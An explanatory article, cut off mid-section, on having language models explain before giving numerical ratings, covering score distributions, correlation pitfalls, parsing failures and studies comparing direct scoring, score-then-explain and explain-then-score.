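# Asking a Language Model to Explain Before It Rates: Two-Step Chain-of-Thought Elicitation and Its Effect on Numerical Scores

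## How a language model produces a score, and how a change in scores is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers, teachers and companies also use these models to give numerical ratings, such as how good an essay is out of 5, how wrong an act was, or how severe a patient's depression looks from the clinic's notes. The quickest method is direct scoring, where the prompt asks only for the number. Many users instead have the model write an explanation first and then give the score, often in two separate prompts. They hope the explanation will improve the score, or at least show where it came from.

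Both hopes depend on how a model produces a score, and on what "improve" could mean when there is no recorded correct score.

### Graded judgements

A graded judgement places something on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 7, rather than giving a yes or a no. The steps on the scale are not always equal. The gap between a 6 and a 7 may mean more to the people using it than the gap between a 3 and a 4.

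AI researchers often use one language model to grade another's output, because there is more of it than people could read. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, notes that they are now used in health care to mark answers against criteria written by experts. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and two people marked the open-ended answers that various models had given to Japan's national school test. In science, GPT-4o ranked the models in much the same order as the human markers did. In Japanese, the rankings were unrelated, though the test had few open-ended questions, especially in that subject.

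In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, GPT-4o rated the severity of patients' depression from clinical notes. Language researchers need ratings of thousands of words before they can run an experiment, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt that works for this. The prompt asks how concrete a word is, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). It gives three sample words for each end of the scale, including "hope" and "although" for 1 and "bat" and "blackbird" for 5. It then tells the model to answer with only a number, which makes it a pure example of direct scoring.

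### From tokens to a score

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "picture" is one token and "picnic" is two. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares each step to rolling a die with billions of sides, where likelier words are on more sides. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

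In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Each token a language model generates depends on the prompt and on every token it has already written. Those earlier tokens are input to the model in the same way as the prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5. At the point in the reply where the score goes, the model assigns a probability to each number from 1 to 5. Those probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are the score distribution. The user normally sees only one score, which is either sampled from this distribution or its most likely value.

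An invented example shows how much can go missing. A judge rates two essays. For the first, the probabilities are 0.1 on a score of 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. For the second, they are 0.1 on 2, 0.3 on 3 and 0.6 on 4. The mode of a distribution is its most probable score, and here it is 4 for both essays. The mean weights each score by its probability:

- First essay: 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2
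- Second essay: 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.5

The two essays therefore have the same most probable score, but the first has a much higher mean. If an explanation shifted the first essay's distribution to match the second's, a user who looked only at the most probable score would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes the more general point that many different distributions have the same mode and so get the same score. Taking the mean also loses information, since a judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the whole distribution and reduce it to a number only at the end.

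The choice between the mean and the mode affects how well a judge's scores match human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often a judge gave the higher score to whichever of two answers people had preferred. The mean agreed with people more often than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set. Ties explain much of the difference. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, with no explanation, the mode tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the mean favored the answer people preferred 72% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The gain can be small, though. In *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, which used words peculiar to Singapore English, weighting GPT-4's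 ratings by probability raised their correlation with human ratings from 0.33 to 0.39 for humor, but only from 0.76 to 0.78 for pleasantness.

Not every provider shows users the probabilities. Researchers can instead ask for the same rating many times and average the answers. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) averaged 20 ratings for each sentence. Asking for decimals is less dependable. Conde and colleagues report that, in one case, GPT-4o still tended to give whole numbers after the prompt had allowed decimals.

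### Chain of thought, and the missing answer key

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 Google paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues. They put a few solved problems into the prompt, with the working written out in words, for the model to imitate. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. With eight such examples, Google's largest model at the time, PaLM 540B, set a new record on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

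Wei and colleagues credit the idea of written steps to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model to solve word problems through explanations in ordinary language. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model could write such steps with only a prompt and no extra training. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

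In direct scoring, the model draws a score s from P(s | x), where x is the input. If it first writes an explanation e, it draws the score from P(s | x, e). The model is the same in both cases, and only the text before the score differs.

The test of success used for the apple problem is harder to apply to ratings. Wei and colleagues used arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles, such as tracking a coin through several flips. All had known answers, so more correct answers meant a better method. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, later collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that most of the benefit was on symbolic, mathematical and logic tasks, with average gains of 14.2, 12.3 and 6.9 points. On all other tasks, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

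Most ratings belong to "everywhere else". In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who worked with content guidelines at Netflix, attribute the difference to the lack of both an agreed correct line of reasoning and a reliable way to check the result. Their tasks required yes-or-no answers, and a seven-point scale leaves even more room for reasonable people to differ.

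Human ratings therefore have to serve as the answer key, and their quality varies widely. Amouyal and colleagues randomly split the people who had rated the plausibility of sentences into two halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.94. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158, so a judge that disagrees with one of them has not clearly made a mistake. People also disagree on some moral questions, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people well on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but less well as the human consensus weakened.

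*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for a judge. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but judges can exceed it when scores are averaged, because averages are steadier than individual scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models across many languages, the average of three LLM judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people, while the scores of two randomly chosen people correlated at about 0.71.

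### Four things an explanation could change

Asking for an explanation could raise or lower the average score, change the spread of the scores, or change the ranking of the essays. It could also move the scores closer to or further from those that people give. We can measure the first three effects by comparing the model's scores with and without an explanation, but measuring the last also requires scores from human raters.

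These effects can occur separately, and the usual statistics differ in which ones they detect. The invented table below shows ratings of the same five items by people and by three judges.

| Rater | Scores for items A to E | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 1.41 | | |
| Shifted judge | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
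| Squeezed judge | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Reordered judge | 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 4.0 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The shifted judge gets every single item wrong by a full point and has a perfect correlation. The formula for Pearson's correlation shows why:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human score, y is the judge's score, and bars mark averages. Adding 1 to every y also raises the average ȳ by 1, so y − ȳ doesn't change. Multiplying every y by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by that constant, which cancels. Spearman's correlation, the other common choice, uses only the rank order, so a shift doesn't change it either.

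Which judge is worst depends on how the scores are used. The reordered judge is worst for picking the best item, because it prefers D to E. But with a pass mark of 5, it passes only D and E, as people do, while the shifted judge also passes C and the squeezed judge fails D. A steady shift is the easiest fault to repair, given some human ratings to measure it by. Amouyal and colleagues fitted a straight line that converts model ratings into human ones, but no such line can fix items ranked in the wrong order.

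Spread has two meanings. The table shows spread across items, which is how much of the scale a judge uses. Each item's score distribution also has a spread, and an explanation can narrow it without moving the items' scores closer together.

Careful evaluations report both level and correlation. The three judges in *M-GATE* had a correlation of 0.78 but scored 0.21 points below the human raters on average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models correlated only weakly with people, at 0.275 and 0.340, and also scored too high, one by 23.04 points on average and the other by 9.54. Many papers also report kappa, which measures how often two raters agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In the depression study, GPT-4o's kappa against the average human rating was 0.85.

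Another weakness of correlation is that it depends on the range of the items. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies judges that rate whether two records describe the same thing. Three judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.860 to 0.920 over all pairs, but at only 0.228 to 0.412 on the pairs that truly matched. People had scored all the matching pairs high, so there was almost no ranking for the judges to reproduce. The prompt had also revealed the correct label, so bias may have contributed to the drop.

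### Moral ratings that correlate and still differ

A wide range of items has the opposite effect and inflates the correlation. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and human averages over 464 scenarios, and some researchers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and a rater can achieve a high correlation over that range without getting any single score right.

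In a *Scientific Reports* paper described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but still differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower. The scores for good and bad acts therefore kept their order but spread away from the middle, the reverse of the squeezed judge.

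The models also used very little of the scale. One gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere between two whole numbers. But the models also gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently. Both models are old, so the size of the gaps may not hold for current ones, but the lesson about correlation doesn't depend on the model.

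Schröder and colleagues found a similar stretch in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. People's ratings of a man who stopped his wife from leaving home or seeing others averaged −3, with a standard deviation of 1.65. The model's ratings averaged −3.98, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The problem also occurs outside moral judgments. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* found that four models' ratings of how easily a word calls up a picture correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 but were distributed differently across the scale.

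How much this matters depends on how fine a distinction the user needs. Amouyal and colleagues could reliably discard implausible sentences using GPT-4's ratings. But the ratings weren't good enough to determine whether two sentences were about equally plausible, even though they correlated with human averages at between 0.78 and 0.92.

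## The two-step procedure, from explanation to score

Two-step elicitation prompts a model twice. The first prompt asks for an explanation. A program then copies the model's explanation into a second prompt, which asks for the score.

The method began as a way to solve arithmetic and logic problems. Wei and colleagues' worked examples had shown the model both how to reason and how to lay out its final answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. Without examples to follow, the reasoning could end in any form, so they sent a second prompt containing the question, the reasoning and an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed the sentence, and a program took the first number in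 the completion.

With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, which fits the pattern that Sprague and colleagues later found across many papers. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems also depended on the opening sentence. It was 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

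### A moral rating, call by call

The same procedure works for ratings. Suppose a researcher wants a model to rate how wrong this invented act is: "Dana finds a wallet containing $200, keeps the cash and mails the wallet back to its owner."

The first prompt gives the description, followed by this instruction: "In three or four sentences, explain what is morally relevant about this act. Do not rate it yet." The model might reply that Dana took someone else's money and could easily have returned it. It might add that mailing the wallet back saved the owner from having to replace cards and documents, and that nothing suggests Dana needed the money.

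The second prompt repeats the description, adds the model's explanation and ends: "On a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong), how wrong was this act? Reply with one whole number." The model replies "5". A short piece of code called a parser extracts the number, checks that it is a whole number from 1 to 7 and saves it. A careful researcher also saves the explanation, because several kinds of failure may not show in the number alone.

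### The sum over possible explanations

The model could have explained Dana's act in many other ways, and some of them would have led to a different score. The probability that it writes a particular explanation e and then gives a score s is P(e | x) × P(s | x, e), where x is the item together with its instructions. Adding this up over every possible explanation gives the overall probability of the score:

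P(s | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) × P(s | x, e)

To see how this works, pretend that only two explanations are possible. One dwells on the theft and has a probability of 0.7. After it, the model gives a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 6 with probability 0.2. The other dwells on the returned wallet and has a probability of 0.3. After it, the model is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. The overall probabilities are then:

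- Score of 3: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Score of 4: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Score of 5: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- Score of 6: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The mean is 4.69. A researcher who runs the procedure once gets a score from only one of the two branches.

There are far too many possible explanations to list, so researchers estimate the sum by running the procedure several times and averaging. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), two models each rated every one of 1,000 prompt-and-response pairs 30 times, writing feedback before each rating.

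The sum can differ from the result of direct scoring. A direct prompt contains different instructions, so its x is different. The way a model works also doesn't guarantee that its immediate score will equal the average of the scores it would give after explaining.

### When two calls equal one

Splitting the work into two calls does not by itself change the probability of generating the explanation e followed by the score s, provided the second prompt is exactly the first prompt followed by e. The model then continues from the same text as it would partway through a single reply.

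Many current judges therefore produce the explanation and the score in one call. The prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) calls for a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 with no text after it. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* calls for a line of feedback, then a line with a score from 0 to 4.

In practice, the second prompt usually adds text that the model didn't write, and the wording of that text can have a large effect. Kojima and colleagues tested two closing phrases on a set of yes-or-no questions. Without reasoning, the model got 12.7% right after "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% after "The answer is". Guessing should get about half right, so many of the replies to the longer phrase probably contained no yes or no that the parser could read. With reasoning, the longer phrase gave 54.8%. Anyone who compared only the results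 for the longer phrase would credit reasoning with a gain of 42 points, even though the shorter phrase came within half a point of that accuracy without reasoning. Comparisons of direct scoring with explain-then-score can mislead in the same way.

Chat software usually adds hidden markers that show who wrote each message, so a pasted explanation may reach the model as the user's words rather than its own. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several judges, sends raw text without these markers.

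Truncation also changes the text. Kojima and colleagues limited most of their models' replies to 128 tokens, which could cut off long reasoning mid-sentence. The second prompt would still ask for an answer, whereas in a one-call design the same limit could end the reply before any score appeared.

Two calls also let the researcher use different settings for the explanation and the score. For example, a high temperature in the first call gives varied explanations, while a temperature of zero in the second returns the most probable score for each one. A single reply normally has one temperature throughout. Kojima and colleagues used the most probable token at every step in both calls, so their procedure produced only one explanation per question.

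Finally, a different model can do the scoring. If model A explains and model B scores, the formula becomes

P(s | x) = Σₑ P_A(e | x) × P_B(s | x, e)

and the result mixes A's choice of what to discuss with B's way of turning reasons into numbers. Reasoning models complicate this further, because they may write a new chain of thought in the second call. The saved explanation is then only part of the text that came before the score.

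### Free-form reasons or a fixed list

In the Dana example, the model chose which considerations to mention, but even a free-form prompt can influence that choice. *Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors* (2022), which borrowed the two stages from Kojima and colleagues, used the opening sentence to have the model look at game events as a designer or player would. Other researchers fix the considerations in advance.

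Jin, Levine and colleagues, in *When to Make Exceptions*, did this for moral judgments in 2022. They collected 148 short scenarios about breaking a rule, such as cutting in line, and asked people whether the act was OK. About 88% said that a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar could order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone whose flight left in three hours skip the line. Their method, MoralCoT, asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, a chain of questions based on a theory of how people make exceptions:

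- Does the act violate a rule?
- What is the purpose of the rule?
- Who will be worse off, and by how much?
- Who will be better off, and by how much?
- Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?
- Taking all this into account, is the act OK?

Each new prompt repeated the scenario and all the earlier questions and answers, extending the two-step procedure to more steps. Without the chain, InstructGPT almost always stuck to the rule. With the chain, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of mistake, rose from 53.94 to 64.47. Plain accuracy rose much less, from 64.36% to 66.05%.

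Jin and colleagues also compared the model's probability of answering yes with the share of people who had said yes, which is closer to a graded judgement. The chain did not help here. The average gap stayed at 0.38, and cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mismatches heavily, rose from 1.59 to 3.20. With the chain, the model was better at choosing the majority's side but did not reflect the size of the majority any better. In a separate check of its intermediate answers, the model did about as well as random guessing on the question about the rule's purpose.

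Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, used a looser structure. Their prompt named a country and a topic, such as divorce or drinking alcohol, and asked the model to briefly recall the country's main social norms on the topic, reason about whether the behavior is morally acceptable in that culture, and output a score from −1 to 1. The model did all three steps in one call. They ran the prompt five times for each pair of country and topic, at a temperature of 0.7, and averaged the scores.

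The study tested 20 models against two international surveys. Claude 3 Opus did best on the larger one, reaching a correlation of 0.903 with the survey's averages. But on political violence, the three best models were off by an average of 0.41 on a scale only two points wide.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves the judgments, because for every model the three-step scores matched the surveys better than those from an alternative method. The average gain in correlation was 0.098 on one survey and 0.168 on the other. The alternative method compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence such as "In Germany, divorce is morally good" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "bad". The three-step method had the model reason first, but it also asked for a number and averaged five replies, and any of these differences could have produced the gain.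 Isolating the effect of reasoning would require asking for the same −1 to 1 score five times without it.

Chen and Wan (2024) tested a much stricter structure in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*. They had GPT-4o grade written answers to three university physics questions. Each question had three criteria worth one point each, such as whether the student had mentioned conservation of energy. They asked for reasons before the grade in every prompt so that the reasons could influence the grade.

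Their strictest prompt, called Forced Compare, dictated the reasoning almost word for word. For each criterion, the model had to quote the grading guide, quote the most relevant part of the student's answer and state whether the two were similar, very different or irrelevant to each other. It had to end with "so the grade is 1" or "so the grade is 0". In an earlier study by the same researchers, this kind of template had worked better with the older GPT-3.5 than an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

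With GPT-4o the advantage was gone. The table shows how often its grades differed from those of both human graders, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short grading guide, free reasoning | 22.9% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| Detailed guide, free reasoning | 15.6% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Detailed guide, told to compare | 14.6% | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| Detailed guide, Forced Compare | 28.1% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

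Each figure comes from one run on fewer than 100 answers, and some of the differences are noise. The 19.5% for the simplest prompt on Question 3 was partly luck, because taking the most common grade from five new runs gave 26.0%. But on Question 1, Forced Compare did clearly worse than the looser prompts that used the same guide.

Changing the grading guide had a larger effect than changing the form of the reasoning. Chen and Wan looked at the answers to Question 2 that GPT-4o had misgraded, and found that it was rejecting correct solutions that students had phrased in unexpected ways. They added notes about these cases to the guide, and disagreement with both graders fell from 21.7% to 9.6%. They measured this on the same answers they had used to write the notes, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

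In a further call, GPT-4o received its own reasoning and grades and wrote feedback for the student. Two instructors rated 60 of these messages, and almost all got at least 3 out of 5, meaning they needed at most minor changes.

Chen and Wan's model graded all three criteria in one reply, so what it wrote about the first criterion could affect its grade for the second. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this but costs more. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which rates each field of a model's output, gives prompts for both designs. One design returns an explanation and a rating for every field together, and the other makes a new call for each field.

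### What the scoring model gets to see

Both Kojima et al. and Jin et al. repeated the question in the second prompt, so the score can depend on the item directly as well as on the explanation. If the explanation of Dana's act had left out the $200, the score could still reflect it.

A researcher can instead show the scoring model only the explanation. The score then comes from P(s | e), and the item can affect it only through the explanation. This makes it easier to see where the score came from, but the scoring model cannot detect omissions or correct false statements.

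Mohammadi and colleagues checked the quality of reasoning in a similar way, by having models judge one another's reasoning as valid or invalid with the names of the country and topic removed. The judges could check whether an argument was coherent and matched its score, but not whether it was right about the country. They accepted 76% of the reasoning from OpenAI's o1-mini, although its scores had the lowest correlation with the larger survey of all 20 models, at 0.666. Overall, models whose scores matched that survey more closely did tend to have more of their reasoning accepted, with a correlation of 0.74. For the smaller survey the correlation was 0.39, too weak to distinguish from chance with 20 models.

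Hiding the item makes the most sense when the explanation is supposed to contain everything relevant, as when it lists the errors in a translation. It suits moral ratings less well, because a short summary can easily omit a detail that would have changed a reader's mind.

### G-Eval's steps are a different method

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents a popular method for rating machine-written text, such as summaries of news articles. It also uses the term "chain of thought", but for general evaluation instructions rather than reasons about the item being rated. The prompt describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5, and ends with the heading "Evaluation Steps". The model then writes the instructions: read the article and identify its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score.

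The model writes these steps once for each criterion. For every summary, a program then combines the task description, the steps, the article and the summary, and adds a form marked "scores ONLY", which the model fills in with a number. One published set of steps, for rating how engaging a reply is, includes an instruction to explain the rating briefly, but the form has no place for an explanation.

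G-Eval draws its score from P(s | x, c), where c stands for the steps and is the same for every item. This is direct scoring with longer instructions, since the steps don't describe what is good or bad in a particular summary. Without the steps, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.514 to 0.500.

Liu and colleagues also scored each text by the mean of the score distribution, which they estimated for GPT-4 from 20 sampled scores.

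*Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses G-Eval to rate how informative, coherent and human-sounding replies are, and describes G-Eval's chain of thought as "intermediate instructions". A paper that uses G-Eval has therefore not necessarily tested the effect of explaining each rating.

### Refusals, missing numbers and early verdicts

The procedure can fail without any sign of it in the final scores. Suppose the model replies to the first prompt about Dana that moral questions depend on personal values and that it cannot judge. When the second prompt then requires a number from 1 to 7, the model may well give one, and someone who saved only the numbers would not know that it had first refused to judge.

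Sometimes the reply contains no usable score, and researchers handle this differently. Chen and Wan resent the same prompt until the reply contained a complete set of grades, which required 3 to 10 resends per 100 answers. *VoirDire* discards ratings that are missing, unreadable or outside the scale. Mohammadi and colleagues tried looser rules for finding the number and recorded a score of 0 if those also failed.

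Zero is the least safe of these choices because it is also a real score in the middle of their scale. If four replies give 0.8 and the fifth fails, the average falls to 0.64. Frequent failures would pull scores toward the middle and make the model seem cautious. Their settings made failures more likely, since they limited each reply to 150 tokens and stopped it at the first blank line. A reply with a blank line between two of the three steps would have been cut off before the score. They did not report how often parsing failed.

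Discarding unreadable responses and repeating the request both keep only the explanations that led to a readable score. If a model fails more often on difficult items, the remaining scores overrepresent easy ones, although repeating until success keeps every item in the data.

A parser can also find a number and take the wrong one. If a model answers "On a scale of 1 to 7, this is a 5", a parser that takes the first number records a 1. Kojima and colleagues' program had the same weakness because it took the first capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When their model answered a question about getting in shape with "B, C, and D", the program recorded B, which happened to be correct. A fixed format helps prevent this error. One of the prompts in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* requires the rating in double square brackets,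 and the other accepts only a whole number from 0 to 10 in a separate field. But a required field also forces the model to give a number when the explanation doesn't support one.

An early verdict is harder to detect because the output looks normal. The model might begin its explanation with "This was clearly wrong, a 6 out of 7" and then justify that number. In the second call, P(s | x, e) is likely to be close to 1 for a score of 6, because the model only has to copy it. The 6 came before the reasons, so they could not have affected it, even though the prompts asked for an explanation first.

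Telling the model not to give a rating in the first call removes the number but not phrases such as "clearly wrong". Fixed questions can also lead the model to a verdict before the final question. Once MoralCoT's model has answered that the benefits of breaking a rule outweigh the costs, its final answer is nearly settled. That may be acceptable when weighing costs and benefits is the intended method, but the model has still made the decisive judgment one question earlier. A researcher could delete such statements before the second call, though the model would then score an edited version of its text.

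## Explanation before the score or after it

An early verdict undermines explain-then-score, but researchers can also deliberately ask for the score first. In this order, called score-then-explain, the score cannot depend on the explanation because the model has not written it yet.

This turns the order into a natural experiment. If a model's scores differ between direct scoring and score-then-explain, the explanation's words can't be the cause, which leaves the request for an explanation. If the scores change again when the explanation comes first, the words may be responsible. The total effect of explaining then splits into two parts:

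- Instruction effect = score-then-explain minus direct scoring
- Text effect = explain-then-score minus score-then-explain

The same subtraction works for the average score, the spread of the scores or their correlation with human ratings.

This method has a weakness, because swapping the order also changes the prompt from, for example, "Rate this act, then explain your rating" to "Analyze this act, then rate it." Kojima and colleagues showed with two closing phrases how much a few words can matter, even when the model writes no reasoning. The estimated effect of the text therefore includes any effect of the rewording. The estimate is most convincing when the prompts differ only in the order of two fields, and least convincing when one prompt also tells the model what to discuss. Reasoning models add another problem, because they may write a hidden chain of thought before the score even when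 the score comes first in the visible reply.

### Splitting the change in a model's scores

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested all three conditions with nearly identical prompts. Four OpenAI models, all now several generations old, rated 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model. Each set had at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems, so higher scores were harsher. The prompts asked for JSON, a format that labels each piece of data, and the researchers changed the order by swapping the "score" and "reasons" fields.

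One version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, averaged 3.13 when it gave only a score, 3.26 when it gave the score first and 5.34 when it gave its reasons first.

- Instruction effect: 3.26 − 3.13 = 0.13
- Text effect: 5.34 − 3.26 = 2.08
- Total: 5.34 − 3.13 = 2.21

Almost all of the change appeared only when the reasons came before the score. A later version, gpt-4-1106, showed almost no order effect. Its averages were 6.74, 7.69 and 7.54, so the instruction effect was 0.95 and the text effect was −0.15.

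The table also includes the two GPT-3.5 models and a second way of setting the format. The "described" prompts specified what each field should contain, while the "sample" prompts included a finished reply with a score of 5.

| Model and format | Score only | Score first | Reasons first | Instruction effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-0613, described | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 | +0.63 | +1.12 |
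| gpt-3.5-1106, sample | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 | +0.98 | +2.17 |
| gpt-4-0613, described | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 | +0.13 | +2.08 |
| gpt-4-1106, described | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 | +0.95 | −0.15 |
| gpt-4-1106, sample | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 | −0.63 | −0.16 |

The last two rows show that the instruction effect depends on the particular prompt as well as the model. Asking gpt-4-1106 for reasons made it rate more harshly with one format and more leniently with the other, so a single comparison can be wrong about even the direction of the effect.

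The prompts also contained five special rules, including one to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and retested one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the scores differed less between conditions. They suggest that writing the reasons first helps a model follow a task's requirements. This explanation fits the results, but they collected no human ratings, so nobody can tell whether 3.26 or 5.34 was closer to the right score.

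### Agreement with people

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rate summaries from the SummEval dataset, in which people had rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. Their "rate-explain" prompt asked for a score and then an explanation, and their "analyze-rate" prompt asked for the explanation first. They also tried a "free text" prompt, which asked how good the summary was on the scale but did not restrict the form of the reply. For each summary, they averaged 20 ratings from the model.

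The table shows the Pearson correlations with human ratings. Consistency here means agreement with the facts in the article.

| Quality rated | Score only | Free text | Rate-explain | Analyze-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |

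For coherence, the instruction effect was 0.213 and the text effect was 0.078. For relevance, putting the analysis first lowered the correlation by 0.065. Averaged over the four qualities, the instruction effect was 0.151 and the text effect was 0.026. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the instruction, and it occurred before the model wrote any explanation.

The researchers repeated the test on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 replies in conversations. Rate-explain again beat the bare score on all four qualities. For groundedness, or how well a reply used the facts supplied, the correlation rose from 0.358 to 0.580. The published figures don't establish which order was better, because one set of analyze-rate results is probably a copying mistake. The researchers calculated the correlations in two ways, and the printed analyze-rate results are identical for both, while every other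 row differs. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better. They recommended always asking for an explanation and suggested averaging ratings from both orders.

Asking for an explanation might help even when the model writes it after the score. The researchers conjecture that the request leads the model toward ratings that are easier to explain, and that ratings close to people's are easier to explain.

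The free-text results cast some doubt on this. Most of those replies contained only a number, and the prompt hadn't asked for reasons, yet the correlations for consistency and fluency were slightly higher than with rate-explain. Part of the apparent instruction effect may come from dropping the words "score only". Relevance fits the conjecture better, since free text did no better than the score-only prompt and rate-explain did much better. The paper doesn't directly test whether the model chose ratings that were easier to explain.

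Asking for an explanation also made the ratings less sensitive to temperature. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.557 to 0.548 with rate-explain, and from 0.450 to 0.356 with G-Eval's score-only prompt.

G-Eval's general evaluation steps didn't help consistently. With GPT-3.5, they raised the correlations for coherence, consistency and relevance but lowered the correlation for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, they lowered the correlation for groundedness and barely changed the other three. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt.

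### When more than the order changes

Two other early studies found that explaining first worked better, but their prompts differed in more than order.

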